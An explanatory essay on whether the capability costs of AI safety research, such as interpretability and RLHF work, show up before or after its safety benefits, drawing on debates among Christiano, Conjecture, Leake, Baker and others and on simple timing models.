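# Do the Capability Costs of AI Safety Research Arrive Before or After Its Safety Benefits?

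## What are the costs and benefits of a safety finding, and what does it mean for one to lag?

AI safety research aims to make AI less likely to cause harm, and some of its results also make AI better at its tasks. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) compares training models on mathematics problems with feedback on every step of the reasoning and with feedback on the final answer alone. It reports that step-by-step feedback led to more correct answers and also rewarded reasoning that people could follow and approve.

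People who study the risks of AI disagree about how to count a safety finding that also adds capability, and much of the disagreement is about timing. The added capability may do its harm years before the added safety does any good, or the benefit may come first.

A *safety finding* is a result from research whose stated aim is to make AI systems safer, such as a training method, a way of reading a model's internals or a test. Its *safety benefit* is how much it reduces risk compared with what would have happened without it. Its *capability cost* is the harm it does, on the same comparison, by making AI generally more capable or by bringing dangerous AI sooner. A *lag* is the time from when the finding first circulates until people can observe a given effect of it, so each finding has at least two lags, one for its benefit and one for its cost. The pattern is *costs-first* if people can observe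 the capability cost before most of the safety benefit, and *benefits-first* if they can observe the safety benefit before most of the capability cost.

A gain in capability is a cost only when it makes a catastrophe more likely or brings one closer. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) uses the term "capabilities externalities" for gains in general capability that are side effects of work on a safety goal. It treats their effect on safety as mixed, because a more capable model can avoid mistakes that a weaker one would make but can also do more damage.

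*Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains how faster AI development can itself do harm. Safety researchers study current AI systems and use them as tools. If development goes twice as fast, newer systems replace each generation in half the time, so researchers have half as long to work with it. Every safety project under way loses this time, regardless of which one caused the speed-up.

The benefit also needs a baseline. Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate this with anomaly detection, the ability to notice inputs unlike a model's training data. Image classifiers tend to get better at this as they become more accurate, without special effort. A method that raises both accuracy and anomaly detection along that same trend improves a safety score without making models any safer than ordinary progress would have.

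Even a real improvement on a safety score may not reduce risk. In *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*, Charlie Steiner compares research to the technology tree of a strategy game, in which each discovery opens the way to others. Some branches end in a superintelligent AI that people can live with, and others in one that they cannot. On his view, whether a discovery helps or harms depends on what it leads to and who else is playing, so nobody can tell from the discovery alone.

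### Three routes from safety work to capability

Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, can raise capability in three ways. It can produce a direct insight, when an attempt to make a network easier to understand leads to a design that also performs better. It can motivate other work, when someone with different aims takes an idea from a published result and builds a more efficient model. It can also provide tools that speed iteration, because an engineer who can check whether a network has learned a concept can correct its training sooner than one who has to guess.

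*Features as Rewards* (2026) is a recent example of the tool route. It used features, which are patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as factuality, as the reward signal in training. Researchers had mostly used them to monitor or steer a model while it runs. The resulting version of Gemma-3-12B-IT, a small open model from Google, was 58% less likely to make things up when it ran alongside the detection system, and it kept its scores on standard benchmarks. Fewer fabrications make a model both safer to rely on and a better product.

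None of these routes is specific to interpretability. Any work that reveals how models learn can produce a direct insight, any published result can motivate other people, and anyone can use a good test or measuring instrument. In *Expert Survey* (2025), which covers research priorities in AI reliability and security, one respondent worried that forecasting which abilities larger models will have could enable dual-use advances that offset the safety benefits. Steiner's example is robustness, meaning steady behaviour on unusual inputs. A safety researcher may want it as one part of a larger plan, but another developer can use the same work to extend a model's abilities to new domains and ignore the rest of the plan.

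Steiner distinguishes that instrumental kind of dual use from an inherent kind, in which the safety goal is what customers want. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Steiner finds the inherent kind somewhat less threatening, because a method good enough to make dangerous AI work should also be good enough to make safe AI work. But a method that raises the commercial value of large models can make dangerous ones feasible before anyone knows how to build safe ones.

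The routes should differ in their delays, though this is an inference from how they work, since direct measurements are scarce. A developer can put a direct insight into the next training run, so its lag may be little more than one development cycle. Motivation takes longer, because someone has to notice the result, think of a use for it and make that use work. It is also harder to trace, since the only record of the influence may be a citation. A tool adds nothing until it works on the models developers care about. After that, it saves a little time in every round of development, so its effect accumulates gradually and has no single date.

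### The stages of a lag

A lag has four stages. *Circulation* begins when people other than the discoverers can read the finding. *Uptake* begins when someone starts to build on it. *Working use* begins when it becomes part of a system or procedure in practical use, and the *visible effect* comes when people can observe a change in capability or in risk. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan divides the path of AI in general into similar stages, from invention (language models) through innovation (a code editor built on one) to diffusion (individuals who make simple apps with it). He stresses the big gap between models and products. A safety finding has a similar gap to cross before it produces either capability costs or safety benefits.

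Medical researchers have studied such delays for longer, and have struggled to measure them consistently. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers that estimated the time from health research to practice, and found few that they could compare. Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015), in *How long does biomedical research take?*, point out that three separate estimates of 17 years measured different but overlapping parts of the process. To make measurement more consistent, they chose 11 markers from nearly 200 candidates, including the main publication, regulatory approval and first routine use. They preferred events with an unambiguous date that could be looked up. They also laid out the stages as overlapping tracks, because laboratory research on a treatment continues after patients have begun to receive it.

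Here too, the stages need not come in order, because a company may be using a safety method before anyone outside has read about it. The choice of markers can also determine whether the cost or the benefit appears to come first. Someone who dates the capability cost from uptake, when a rival first builds on the finding, but dates the safety benefit from its visible effect, will almost always find that the cost comes first.

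### When an effect happens and when anyone can see it

An effect can exist for months before outsiders can notice it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026. In testing, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The company described this on April 7 in a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and risks, and at that point gave access only to a small number of partners. The first Mythos-class model reached the public on June 9 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Whatever the model contributed to work inside Anthropic could have begun in February, fifteen weeks before the public release.

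Such gaps are common. OpenAI had GPT-4 in house for six months before release, as Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*. The later Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 also appear to have been used internally first. Outsiders miss much in the meantime because internal use generates none of the user reports, independent analysis and press coverage that follow a public release, and information leaves the company only when the company decides to disclose it (Kwon and Casper, 2026, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*). The gap could grow for the models that matter most to the pace of research. Of the 20 AI researchers who gave a clear answer on this in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected a public release.

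Publication adds a further delay, even for models that anyone can use. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) compares the date of each of 5,775 studies with the release date of the newest model family the study names. The mean gap rose from about four months in early 2023 to about eighteen in the second quarter of 2026. Part of the rise is mechanical, because the gap grows with time for any family that has no new releases. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, find that across applied fields, the median paper tested models that were already well behind the best one publicly available at the time of testing. Neither study looks at safety findings, but anyone who relies on published evaluations to date a finding's effects, good or bad, will date them too late.

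### Counterfactual acceleration

Both definitions compare the world with what would otherwise have happened, which is often that someone else makes the same discovery later. *Superintelligence 29*, a reading-group summary of the last chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes a discovery as moving the arrival of information earlier. *Counterfactual acceleration* is how much earlier a capability arrives than it would have without the finding.

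Suppose a finding circulates in January 2027 and another group would otherwise have published it in July. Suppose also that its capability gain takes one year to arrive and its safety gain takes four. The finding then brings the capability gain in January 2028 instead of July 2028, and the safety gain in January 2031 instead of July 2031. The cost is having the capability six months early, and the benefit is having the safety method six months early. It would be a mistake to count everything the capability ever does as a cost of the finding, or all the safety that follows as a benefit. The lags affect when each six-month difference occurs, but not how long it lasts.

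Disagreements about real cases tend to narrow once both sides use this measure. In the comments on Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a critic estimated the effect of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot trained with RLHF, at about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano replied that replaceability was a "huge correction term" and that it was better to ask how many dollars had moved forward in time, and by how much. By the end, both were guessing at the same quantity, which was how much sooner the chatbot's release would bring advanced AI. Christiano guessed one to four weeks and the critic guessed eight to sixteen, though these are rough guesses by interested participants.

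Replaceability can be overstated. Hundreds of thousands of people work on AI, but someone else would not necessarily have made a given discovery within days, because far fewer people work on any one topic. Steiner notes that one large machine-learning conference in 2022 had about 50 papers on robustness in deep learning, so one good paper would be about a fiftieth of that subfield's work there. Steiner guesses that the number of people doing work relevant to superintelligent AI in particular is closer to ten.

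The cost and the benefit also need not both arrive six months sooner. If the finding has an obvious commercial use, rivals would probably have reached that use soon anyway, while years might have passed before anyone took an interest in its safety use. The finding then brings the benefit forward by much more than the cost. It can bring the cost forward by more when a safety team works on something years before companies see a profit in it.

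### A problem of knowledge and a problem of value

A lag raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is what a reviewer can know about a finding early on. In the illustration above, someone who reviews the finding in 2029 sees a capability gain and no safety gain, and will judge it too harshly if the safety gain is still on its way. If the lags were swapped, the same reviewer would judge it too generously. In both cases, the reviewer could have predicted the direction of the error from the lags. Waiting corrects the error, and the delay in seeing an effect doesn't make the effect any smaller.

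The early record is even harder to interpret because of *overhang*, which is capability that existing models or hardware could support but nobody has yet drawn out. Christiano attributes much of ChatGPT's impact to a gap between what language models could already do and what people believed they could do, and he expected that gap to close soon anyway. If he is right, part of what looked like new capability in late 2022 was existing capability that people had suddenly noticed, and attributing all of it to the newest training method would overstate that method's capability cost.

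The second question concerns value, and waiting does not help with it. The *deadline* is the date when AI able to cause a catastrophe arrives, after which further safety findings come too late. If the deadline in the illustration falls in 2030, a safety method that arrives in 2031 is worth nothing against that catastrophe, however good it is. The harsh reviewer of 2029 is then right, though for a reason that does not appear in the record. This question depends on when an effect happens, so a safeguard that prevents a disaster in 2029 counts as a benefit in 2029, even if nobody can show that it worked until 2032.

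The value of a head start also depends on the deadline. If the deadline falls in April 2031, between the January arrival and the July one, the method is ready in time only because of the six-month head start. If it falls in 2035, the other group would have supplied the method in time anyway, so the early finder contributes only what people built on it during those six months. If a capability gain brings the deadline forward by three months, every safety method that would have become ready in those three months will come too late, including methods unrelated to the original finding.

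## What are the arguments that costs surface first, and that benefits do?

A safety finding has no effect until somebody uses it, so the argument about timing is mostly about who uses findings and how soon. People who expect costs first point to the size of the industry that wants more capable AI. Those who expect benefits first reply that safety researchers choose projects with a safety use in mind, which gives that use a head start. Much of the exchange took place in blog posts and comment threads in 2023 and 2024, and the participants offered reasons and guesses far more often than measurements.

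### Why costs might come first

Garrett Baker made the costs-first argument briefly in a discussion of H3, a language-model design whose creators drew on interpretability research. He argued that people can use any advance in interpretability to make AI more capable or to help with alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the goals people intend. Alignment is harder and has fewer people working on it, so even an advance well suited to alignment may go mainly to capability. Baker later added that he did not doubt improvements in alignment would come. But he expected large capability improvements "before and at the same time as" those, and he doubted that the alignment improvements would make up for them.

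AI safety researchers are indeed far outnumbered. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* cites an estimate, now old, of 300 full-time technical researchers in AI safety. That is roughly one in every thousand people who work on AI.

In *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, Tamsin Leake (2024) concluded that alignment researchers should share their ideas only in private, with people they trust. Leake argued that an aligned superintelligence is much harder to build than a superintelligence of any kind, and that the people trying to build any kind are more numerous and better funded, so a public result helps them more. Leake also supposed that people drawn to alignment tend to reason better about what their problem requires, so they are more likely to have had the idea already and gain less from reading it. That is the weakest step in the argument, and Leake offered no evidence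 for it.

A stronger argument that costs surface first is that improving a model tolerates more error than making it safe. Leake argues that any design for an aligned AI is a few changes away from an unaligned one, and that no alignment plan fails harmlessly if someone carries it out badly. A developer who wants a better model can try a half-understood idea and keep it if the model improves, but someone who wants to rely on the same idea for safety has to get it right. Leake adds that alignment takes more sequential work, in which one step has to finish before the next can start.

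Capability gains also bring quick rewards. A developer can soon test a new idea on a standard benchmark, and customers will pay for a better model. In a comment on Leake's post, habryka wrote that companies can earn billions or trillions of dollars from more capable AI, while the risk of catastrophe falls on everyone and no price reflects it. Benchmarks only make a gain visible sooner, but sales can make the harm itself arrive sooner, because revenue from a better product pays for larger models. People have no benchmark for the catastrophes that a safety method averted, so if costs appear first in a record, that will be partly because they are easier to measure.

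Another argument is that capability gains may require less understanding of models than alignment does. Rob Bensinger, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that Nate Soares was asked what kind of alignment result would impress him. Soares said he would be impressed if researchers understood models well enough to predict the next generation's abilities and quirks before running it. He cautioned that such knowledge may lend itself "more (and sooner) to capabilities before alignment". Bensinger also relays an example that suggests why. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, worked out how a small network does modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face. If nobody had already known the network's method, his work would have taught people a new way to add.

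When AI safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan asked colleagues whether people should publish interpretability work, one respondent set a similar bar. The respondent thought that alignment and the detection of deception probably require enough understanding to write a language model by hand, with no numerical training, that performs about as well as GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Anyone who could do that could probably also build much better models, since developers found today's designs largely by guesswork and are unlikely to be near the limits of their hardware and data. If this is right, one good hint is enough to improve capabilities, while the safety gain requires understanding most of how a model works, so the capability gain will come first even if equal numbers of people are working on each.

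Finally, many safety methods bring no benefit until dangerous models exist. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* points out that current alignment methods rely on human supervision, which will no longer be reliable once models surpass people. It says researchers can study this problem scientifically as models get more advanced. Nobody can realistically test a method for supervising superhuman AI until there are models close to that level, whereas developers can try a capability gain on existing models.

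The wait for relevant models gets shorter as AI advances, and for some dangers it is already over. Researchers working on defences against automated hacking, for instance, have had a model that can hack since Claude Mythos Preview. The argument therefore supports a costs-first pattern much better for older safety findings than for new ones. A capability gain may also bring the necessary test models sooner, which is one reason some people think an early cost can be partly offset.

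### Why benefits might come first

The main argument that benefits come first is that research mostly achieves what it aims at. A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, which gave grants for work on catastrophic risks, made this argument in 2023. The manager guessed that targeted, non-foundational research is probably ten times as effective as research that bears on a goal only incidentally, but was unsure of the exact multiplier. If so, safety research would do much more for safety than for capability, and much less for capability than capability research does.

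Rough arithmetic strongly supports this as a claim about size. Suppose that 300 people work on safety and 300,000 on capability, and that a safety researcher contributes a tenth as much to capability as a capability researcher does. Together, the safety researchers then add as much to capability as 30 more capability researchers would, an increase of 0.01%. The same 300 people supply nearly all the deliberate progress in safety. So the imbalance in numbers that worries Baker and Leake also makes the typical safety finding a very small share of progress in capability.

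Averages can mislead here, because a few findings account for most of the effects. Hobbhahn and Chan describe the effects of research as heavy-tailed and give the example of the original paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which affected the whole field. One safety finding with that much influence would outweigh the combined effects of the thirty imaginary researchers. The fund manager said that when people in the AI safety community had advanced capability, the great majority had been trying to. GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, was not a side effect of alignment research. The manager made an exception for the people who began applied work on RLHF, but was unsure how much difference they had made.

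The manager was probably Chan. The manager mentions a job at ARC Evals, an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities. In *All of LawrenceC's Comments + Replies*, Chan, writing as LawrenceC, recalls working there and being involved with the fund. He also co-wrote *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* with Linch, calebp and others. If the manager was Chan, the tenfold guess and the argument about weak tools below are less independent than they look.

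In a reply to Leake's post, the commenter leogao argued that it is hard to think of ideas that help capability much, and harder still to get anyone to adopt them. Capability researchers come across far more ideas than they can try and have little knowledge of which are correct, so they ignore most of them until someone produces strong experimental evidence. Another commenter agreed and added that the frontier of capability research is distant and partly secret, so people outside the large companies tend to overrate how new their insights are. A safety researcher is much closer to the frontier of their own subfield. On this account, a safety finding reaches the people who want it almost immediately, but it improves capabilities only after someone in another field notices it, believes it and tests it at scale.

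Hobbhahn and Chan gave a different reason to expect capability costs to arrive late. They thought it likely that better interpretability tools help capabilities roughly in proportion to how much they help alignment. If so, interpretability may have led to very few capability gains by then only because its tools were too far behind the best models to be useful to anyone, and the costs would appear once the tools caught up. Some people had taken the lack of gains as a sign that the field was harmless. Hobbhahn and Chan also warned that a researcher who publishes five minor results without harm has learned little about what a major one would do.

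This reasoning implies that the benefit comes late too, as Hobbhahn and Chan acknowledged. Nanda, whom they consulted, expected real success in interpretability to be useful for both safety and capabilities, with the two closely correlated. In that case, the cost and the benefit would arrive together. The benefit can come first only if some safety uses work with weak tools, and some probably do. A probe, a simple detector for whether a model represents a given concept, needs only a crude reading of the model's internals, while redesigning a model usually takes deeper insight. Hobbhahn and Chan regarded work on detection as fairly low in risk because it seldom has wider implications.

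In the GPT-2 argument, by contrast, the capability use needs less understanding than the safety use. Each view fits some uses. Catching a known kind of misbehaviour needs less understanding than designing a new architecture, but establishing that a model has no hidden goals needs more. People who picture the first kind of safety benefit will tend to expect benefits first, and those who picture the second will tend to expect costs first, even if they agree on the facts.

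Some safety findings may never advance capabilities. Stephen Casper, who was also consulted, pointed out that many techniques for making networks more interpretable also make them perform worse, such as forcing information through a narrow bottleneck or splitting a network into separate modules. A developer who only wants performance has little reason to copy them.

### Does a larger workforce mean a shorter lag?

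Baker and Leake both reason from the number of people who want capability gains to what happens to a finding. A larger workforce could shorten the lag, or it could simply make the eventual effect bigger. A simple model helps to tell these apart. Suppose that *n* people read a finding and could use it, and that each has a chance *r* per year of working out a good use. The average wait for the first good use is then 1/(*nr*) years. After that comes a development time of *d* years, for building the thing, testing it at scale and putting it into a model. Extra readers do little to shorten *d*, since a training run takes about as long however many people want the result. The whole lag is:

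L = 1/(*nr*) + *d*

Let *r* be 1% and *d* be two years, both purely for illustration.

| People who could use the finding | Wait for a first use | Whole lag |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 years | 12 years |
| 100 | 1 year | 3 years |
| 1,000 | about 5 weeks | 2.1 years |
| 100,000 | a few hours | 2.0 years |

Growing a field from 10 people to 100 shortens the wait for the first use by nine years, but growing it from 1,000 to 100,000 shortens the wait by only about five weeks. Once a field is large, further growth hardly affects how soon the first use arrives, though it does affect how many uses follow. At these rates, 1,000 people find ten uses a year and 100,000 find a thousand.

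Headcount can still make costs arrive first, but more because the safety field is small than because the capability field is large. If only ten people can build on a safety result, the benefit may be slow because none of them has got round to it. On the capability side, *n* is also far smaller than the number of people who work on AI, since most of them will never read a given safety paper. And *r* is surely higher for safety researchers, because the work is written for them.

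A crowded field also reduces the counterfactual acceleration, since somebody else would probably have found the same trick soon. A commenter who replied to Baker suggested that capability gains may be easier because there are many ways to get them, in which case one more adds little. If there are very few ways to achieve alignment, finding one that works could be very valuable. The commenter did not claim to know whether this is the case, but the fact that capability gains are easier is not enough to show which side gains more.

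Leake's remark about sequential work is a better argument for a long safety lag than the headcount is, because it concerns *d*, which adding people cannot reduce. The strength of the argument depends on what counts as the benefit. Solving alignment as a whole may well take many sequential steps, and a finding that contributes to the first will show its full value only at the end. If only the complete solution counts, costs will nearly always appear to come first. But the same finding might also improve a monitor next year.

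The answer also depends on which marker is used. Baker supported his view by noting that people had tried more often to use interpretability to improve capability than to improve alignment. An attempt shows only uptake, and most attempts fail. Chan replied in the H3 discussion that, as far as he knew, none of the designs described as drawing on interpretability had contributed to a state-of-the-art model. Both statements can be true, and together they suggest that capability researchers pick up interpretability findings quickly, but they don't show how soon that does any harm.

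### Does aim predict speed?

Baker agrees with the fund manager on this question more than their conclusions suggest. He compared two lines of research. Anthropic's work on transformer circuits tried to understand the architecture and its training in general. A smaller group, Team Shard, studied only how models come to have values, and it produced activation additions, a way to steer a model by adding a chosen pattern to its internal state while it runs. By Baker's count, every capability paper that used interpretability relied on Anthropic's line of work, while the only new alignment method to come from interpretability was Team Shard's. He thought this was because researchers without a specific focus find whatever is easiest to find, most of which helps capability, while those who focus on values find things that help alignment. He expected targeted approaches to be faster and cheaper.

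Both of them think that aim matters, but they differ over how much safety research has one. The fund manager's tenfold guess covers targeted research, not foundational research, so it doesn't apply to much of interpretability. Baker knew that his comparison rested on two cases, and the discussion soon complicated it with another steering technique, developed independently at about the same time. That technique grew out of work on a network that plays the board game Othello, which wasn't intended to produce an alignment method.

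In the model above, aim removes most of the first term. Researchers who set out to detect deception already know what they would use a detector for, so there is no wait for someone to think of a use. Aim doesn't change *d*, and it can't bring about the dangerous model that the detector is meant to guard against. It should therefore predict early benefits when the problem already exists in current models, and much less so when the target is an AI that nobody has built.

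A project's aim is also a poor guide to whether costs or benefits come first for methods such as RLHF. Customers and the safety team want the same thing from these methods, so effort that speeds up one use speeds up the other. The commenter who questioned Baker's point about difficulty also observed that a targeted project may solve its own problem quickly, but broader work is more likely to help with problems that nobody yet knew about.

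The tenfold guess doesn't cover timing. A finding could have a safety benefit worth ten units that arrives after four years, and a capability cost of one unit that arrives after one year. Its cost would come first, but the finding would still be well worth having if the deadline is more than four years away. So a person can accept everything the fund manager said about effectiveness and still expect the first visible effect of most safety findings to be a capability gain.

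### Superposition: early benefit, later cost

Each pattern can fit different research, and Baker applied both. His benefits-first example was solving superposition, the way a neural network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons and using each neuron for many concepts. This makes networks hard to interpret because a single neuron's activity has no single meaning. Baker expected a solution to bring many alignment benefits in the short term but do more harm than good in the long term. He concluded that a solution looks better the closer advanced AI is.

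The problem is large. Chan, writing as LawrenceC, discussed an Anthropic study that searched for up to 34 million features in a Claude model. If that model's main internal channel has about 12,000 dimensions, as GPT-3's does, the search allowed for roughly 2,800 times as many features as dimensions.

Baker did not explain why the benefit would come sooner, but one plausible reason is that researchers could immediately apply a method for separating tangled concepts to existing models and look for signs of deception. To turn the same knowledge into a more efficient design, someone would have to invent the design, train a model with it and show that the advantage holds at large scale. Hobbhahn and Chan thought that a breakthrough could reduce the computation transformers need by up to a factor of ten. But they thought a method that merely sorts a model's activity into separate concepts was less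 likely to advance capabilities than a fundamental insight into how transformers pack concepts together throughout the network.

Whether a solution does more good than harm can depend on how many years are counted. Suppose it yields one unit of safety per year from year 1 onwards and two units of harm per year from year 4 onwards. Over the first five years it does more good than harm, but over ten years it does more harm than good.

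| Dangerous AI arrives in | Benefit so far | Cost so far | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Year 4 | 3 | 0 | +3 |
| Year 7 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Year 10 | 9 | 12 | −3 |

A more efficient design that turns up after dangerous AI arrives cannot have brought it closer, so the cost no longer matters by then. Baker's rule holds if dangerous AI arrives in year 4 or later, but fails if it is so close that the solution comes too late to use. A finding with the opposite pattern, an early cost and a larger but later benefit, looks worse the nearer dangerous AI is.

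Leake rejected this kind of reasoning. In reply to the objection that superintelligence may be far away, Leake argued that helping capability more than alignment is bad however far away it is. That is correct if a finding's effects on capability and alignment arrive together, since only their ratio then matters. If they arrive at different times, the finding can help alignment more than capability by one date and less by another, so the result of Leake's test depends on the date.

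### Which findings each side expects to follow which pattern

The sides disagree least about research aimed at one safety problem and most about general accounts of how models work. In the table below, an entry without a name follows from that side's argument, but nobody in the exchange stated it that way.

| Kind of finding | People who stress early costs | People who stress early benefits |
|---|---|---|
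| A general account of how models work | Costs first (Soares, Baker) | Little cost until the tools improve, and perhaps little benefit either (Hobbhahn and Chan) |
| A finding about one safety problem, such as a model's values | Benefits first (Baker) | Benefits first |
| A solution to superposition | Benefits first, with a larger cost later (Baker) | Cost depends on the form of the solution (Hobbhahn and Chan) |
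| A method that also makes a better product, such as RLHF | Costs first | An exception, where the cost may come early |
| A way to supervise superhuman AI | Costs first, because the benefit waits for such AI | Benefits first once such AI is close |

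## Does an early capability cost get paid back later?

An early capability gain may leave developers with less to gain later. Part of the harm is then temporary, and counting each month of early acceleration as a month lost for good overstates the harm. Paul Christiano made this argument in 2023, saying that faster progress now tends to lead to slower progress later. He was commenting on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a post in which people at the AI safety company Conjecture opposed advancing AI capabilities for the sake of alignment.

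Christiano's argument starts from overhang, the untapped capability of existing models and hardware. While people underestimate AI, they spend less on it than they would if they knew what it could do. When they find out, spending jumps and progress becomes faster and more abrupt. A discovery that makes AI look better today uses up some of the overhang, so the later jump is smaller. Christiano would rather see the training runs that produce transformative AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because developers who already spend heavily have less room for a sudden increase.

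Progress also depends on better hardware, newly trained researchers and finished products, which take time however impressive AI is. More impressive AI speeds these up, but by less than the AI itself has advanced. Christiano thought it very plausible that making AI look one year better today would bring advanced AI only half a year closer. He expected the speedup to fade especially quickly for fairly obvious ideas that don't take long to develop, such as RLHF or chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning. If nobody thinks of such an idea now, developers will soon make up the delay.

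Another commenter described when an early speedup would be fully offset by a later slowdown. In the commenter's example, advanced AI is exactly ten years away, and pressing a button makes five years of capability research happen at once, followed by five years with none. Advanced AI still arrives in year ten, but people have better systems to study in the meantime. This requires that someone was nearly certain to use up the overhang anyway, and that the early gain doesn't attract money or lead to new insights. At the opposite extreme, using up the overhang is all it takes to produce dangerous AI. Dangerous AI would then arrive immediately, leaving no later period in which to make up the lost time.

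### The break-even calculation

Christiano also thought that time near the deadline is worth more than time now, because researchers can then study systems that show the dangerous behaviour, and more people work on safety as the danger becomes more immediate. In his example, an advance loses one year now and regains half a year later. If later years are twice as valuable as present ones, the half-year makes up for the lost year. Dangerous AI still arrives half a year sooner, but more of the remaining time falls in the period when safety work does the most good.

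For *d* years lost, a share *r* of them regained, and later years worth *v* times as much as present ones, the calculation is:

net cost = *d* − *rdv* = *d*(1 − *rv*)

The answer is in present years, and a negative cost is a gain. The table gives the result when *d* is one year.

| Share regained (*r*) | Later years worth the same (*v* = 1) | Worth twice as much (*v* = 2) | Worth four times as much (*v* = 4) |
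|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A quarter | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Half | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Three quarters | 0.25 | −0.5 | −2 |

Both *r* and *v* should fall as the deadline approaches. Lost time takes a while to regain, and only time regained before the deadline helps. Later years also can't be worth much more than present ones when the present is already close to the deadline. The formula therefore gives much less weight to capability costs that appear long before dangerous AI than to those that appear just before it.

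Christiano's view of faster progress changed over time in the same way. He thought it had probably switched from good to bad around GPT-3, in 2020. He guessed that if someone had built GPT-3 in 2010, the field might have reached 2023 capabilities by 2018, but further scaling would then have been slower because developers had already made the easy gains, giving the world longer to respond. By 2023, he judged faster progress to be probably net negative, though less bad than it would look to someone who ignored the time regained later. If half the lost time comes back, his judgment implies that he valued a later year less than twice as much as a present one.

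He was not confident in it. He thought most of the safety community's work was at most a tenth as valuable as work done closer to a catastrophe, though he thought the average gap was smaller. If *v* is ten, an advance breaks even if only a tenth of the lost time comes back. He thought it fairly likely that he would later decide he had been wrong, and that safety work in 2023 had mattered so little that faster progress that year was beneficial.

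Conjecture's writers agreed that faster progress had become harmful, but dated the change to GPT-2 or a similar event. Their deeper objection was that expecting a later slowdown to make up for early acceleration assumes the field was always going to arrive at large general-purpose language models. They thought AI could have developed in other ways, for instance through systems that divide problems among smaller models, and that many of these would have been safer. If they are right, an early success can commit the field to a more dangerous kind of AI, and a later slowdown would not undo that harm.

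### Do small early gains compound?

Conjecture's main reply was about *d*, the time initially lost. Conjecture argued that progress looks exponential until a research direction is used up, and that "moving an exponential up, even a little" can have large consequences later. Its graph showed two rising curves, one starting slightly above the other and reaching lethal AI much sooner.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who had worked at DeepMind, objected that the supposedly small gain in the graph equalled between a third and a half of all the progress left before catastrophe. He also rejected the reasoning behind it, arguing that if capability grows exponentially, compounding adds nothing to the time lost. The deadline moves only by the time the rest of the field would have needed to make the same gain.

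Conjecture replied that a discovery that attracts $2 billion of extra investment, growing at 20% a year, adds far more than $2 billion to the total ten years later. That is true, but it doesn't help Conjecture's case about the deadline. If the field already has $10 billion, also growing at 20%, the extra $2 billion puts it exactly one year ahead. After ten years it has $74.3 billion instead of $61.9 billion. The gap has grown to $12.4 billion, but the field would by then add that much in a year without the extra investment, so the lead is still one year.

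The same point holds for capability. Suppose capability *C* doubles every year and the deadline falls when it reaches some level *C\**. The time left is then log₂(*C\**/*C*) years. A one-off gain of 1% shortens this by log₂(1.01), or 0.0144 years, which is about 5 days regardless of *C* or the date of the gain.

Another commenter suggested that Conjecture's claim might hold under hyperbolic growth, in which each increase in capability speeds up the next so strongly that the curve becomes vertical at a finite date. The simplest version is:

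d*C*/d*t* = *kC*²

If the deadline is the date when the curve becomes vertical, the time left is 1/(*kC*), so raising *C* by 1% removes just under 1% of that time. The table compares the two illustrations.

| Time left when the 1% gain arrives | Deadline moves, exponential growth | Deadline moves, hyperbolic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5 days | 36 days |
| 5 years | 5 days | 18 days |
| 1 year | 5 days | under 4 days |

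Shah's rule also works for hyperbolic growth. In either model, a safety finding that saves the field a month of work brings the deadline a month closer. The models differ only on how much time a gain of a given percentage saves. Under hyperbolic growth, the field would need 36 days to make a 1% gain by itself with ten years left, but fewer than four days with one year left, so an early gain brings the deadline closer by more than a later gain of the same percentage.

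The lost days are not equally valuable. Suppose a day one year before the deadline is worth ten times as much as a day ten years before it. Under hyperbolic growth, the 1% gain then does the same harm at either date, because losing 36 early days is as bad as losing 3.6 late ones. Under exponential growth, it does ten times as much harm when it comes late. So an early cost is worse than an equal late one only if growth is close to hyperbolic and late time is worth less than ten times as much as early time. Neither model includes repayment, because each model's speed of progress depends only on current capability. Repayment would make the early cost even smaller.

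Christiano also estimated the size of the capability cost relative to the value of the safety work. He guessed that people working on existential safety make up 1% to 10% of AI researchers, and that when they ignore side effects, they speed up capabilities about a tenth as much as they would by working on capabilities directly. He assumed that speeding up capabilities by a month does ten times as much harm as speeding up safety by a month does good. Multiplying these three numbers gives a capability cost of 1% to 10% of the value of the safety work, and after further corrections his own estimate was about 1%. He said the second number, one tenth, was the most disputed. It seemed to him that many people in the safety community thought safety researchers speed up capabilities as much as capability researchers do, which would make the cost 10% to 100% of the value.

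### Is progress faster than exponential?

Measurements up to early 2025 favour the exponential model. METR, an independent group that assesses AI risk, measures the time horizon of AI agents, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that an agent completes with 50% success. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an exponential curve fits the time horizons of models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola does, with the horizon doubling about every seven months.

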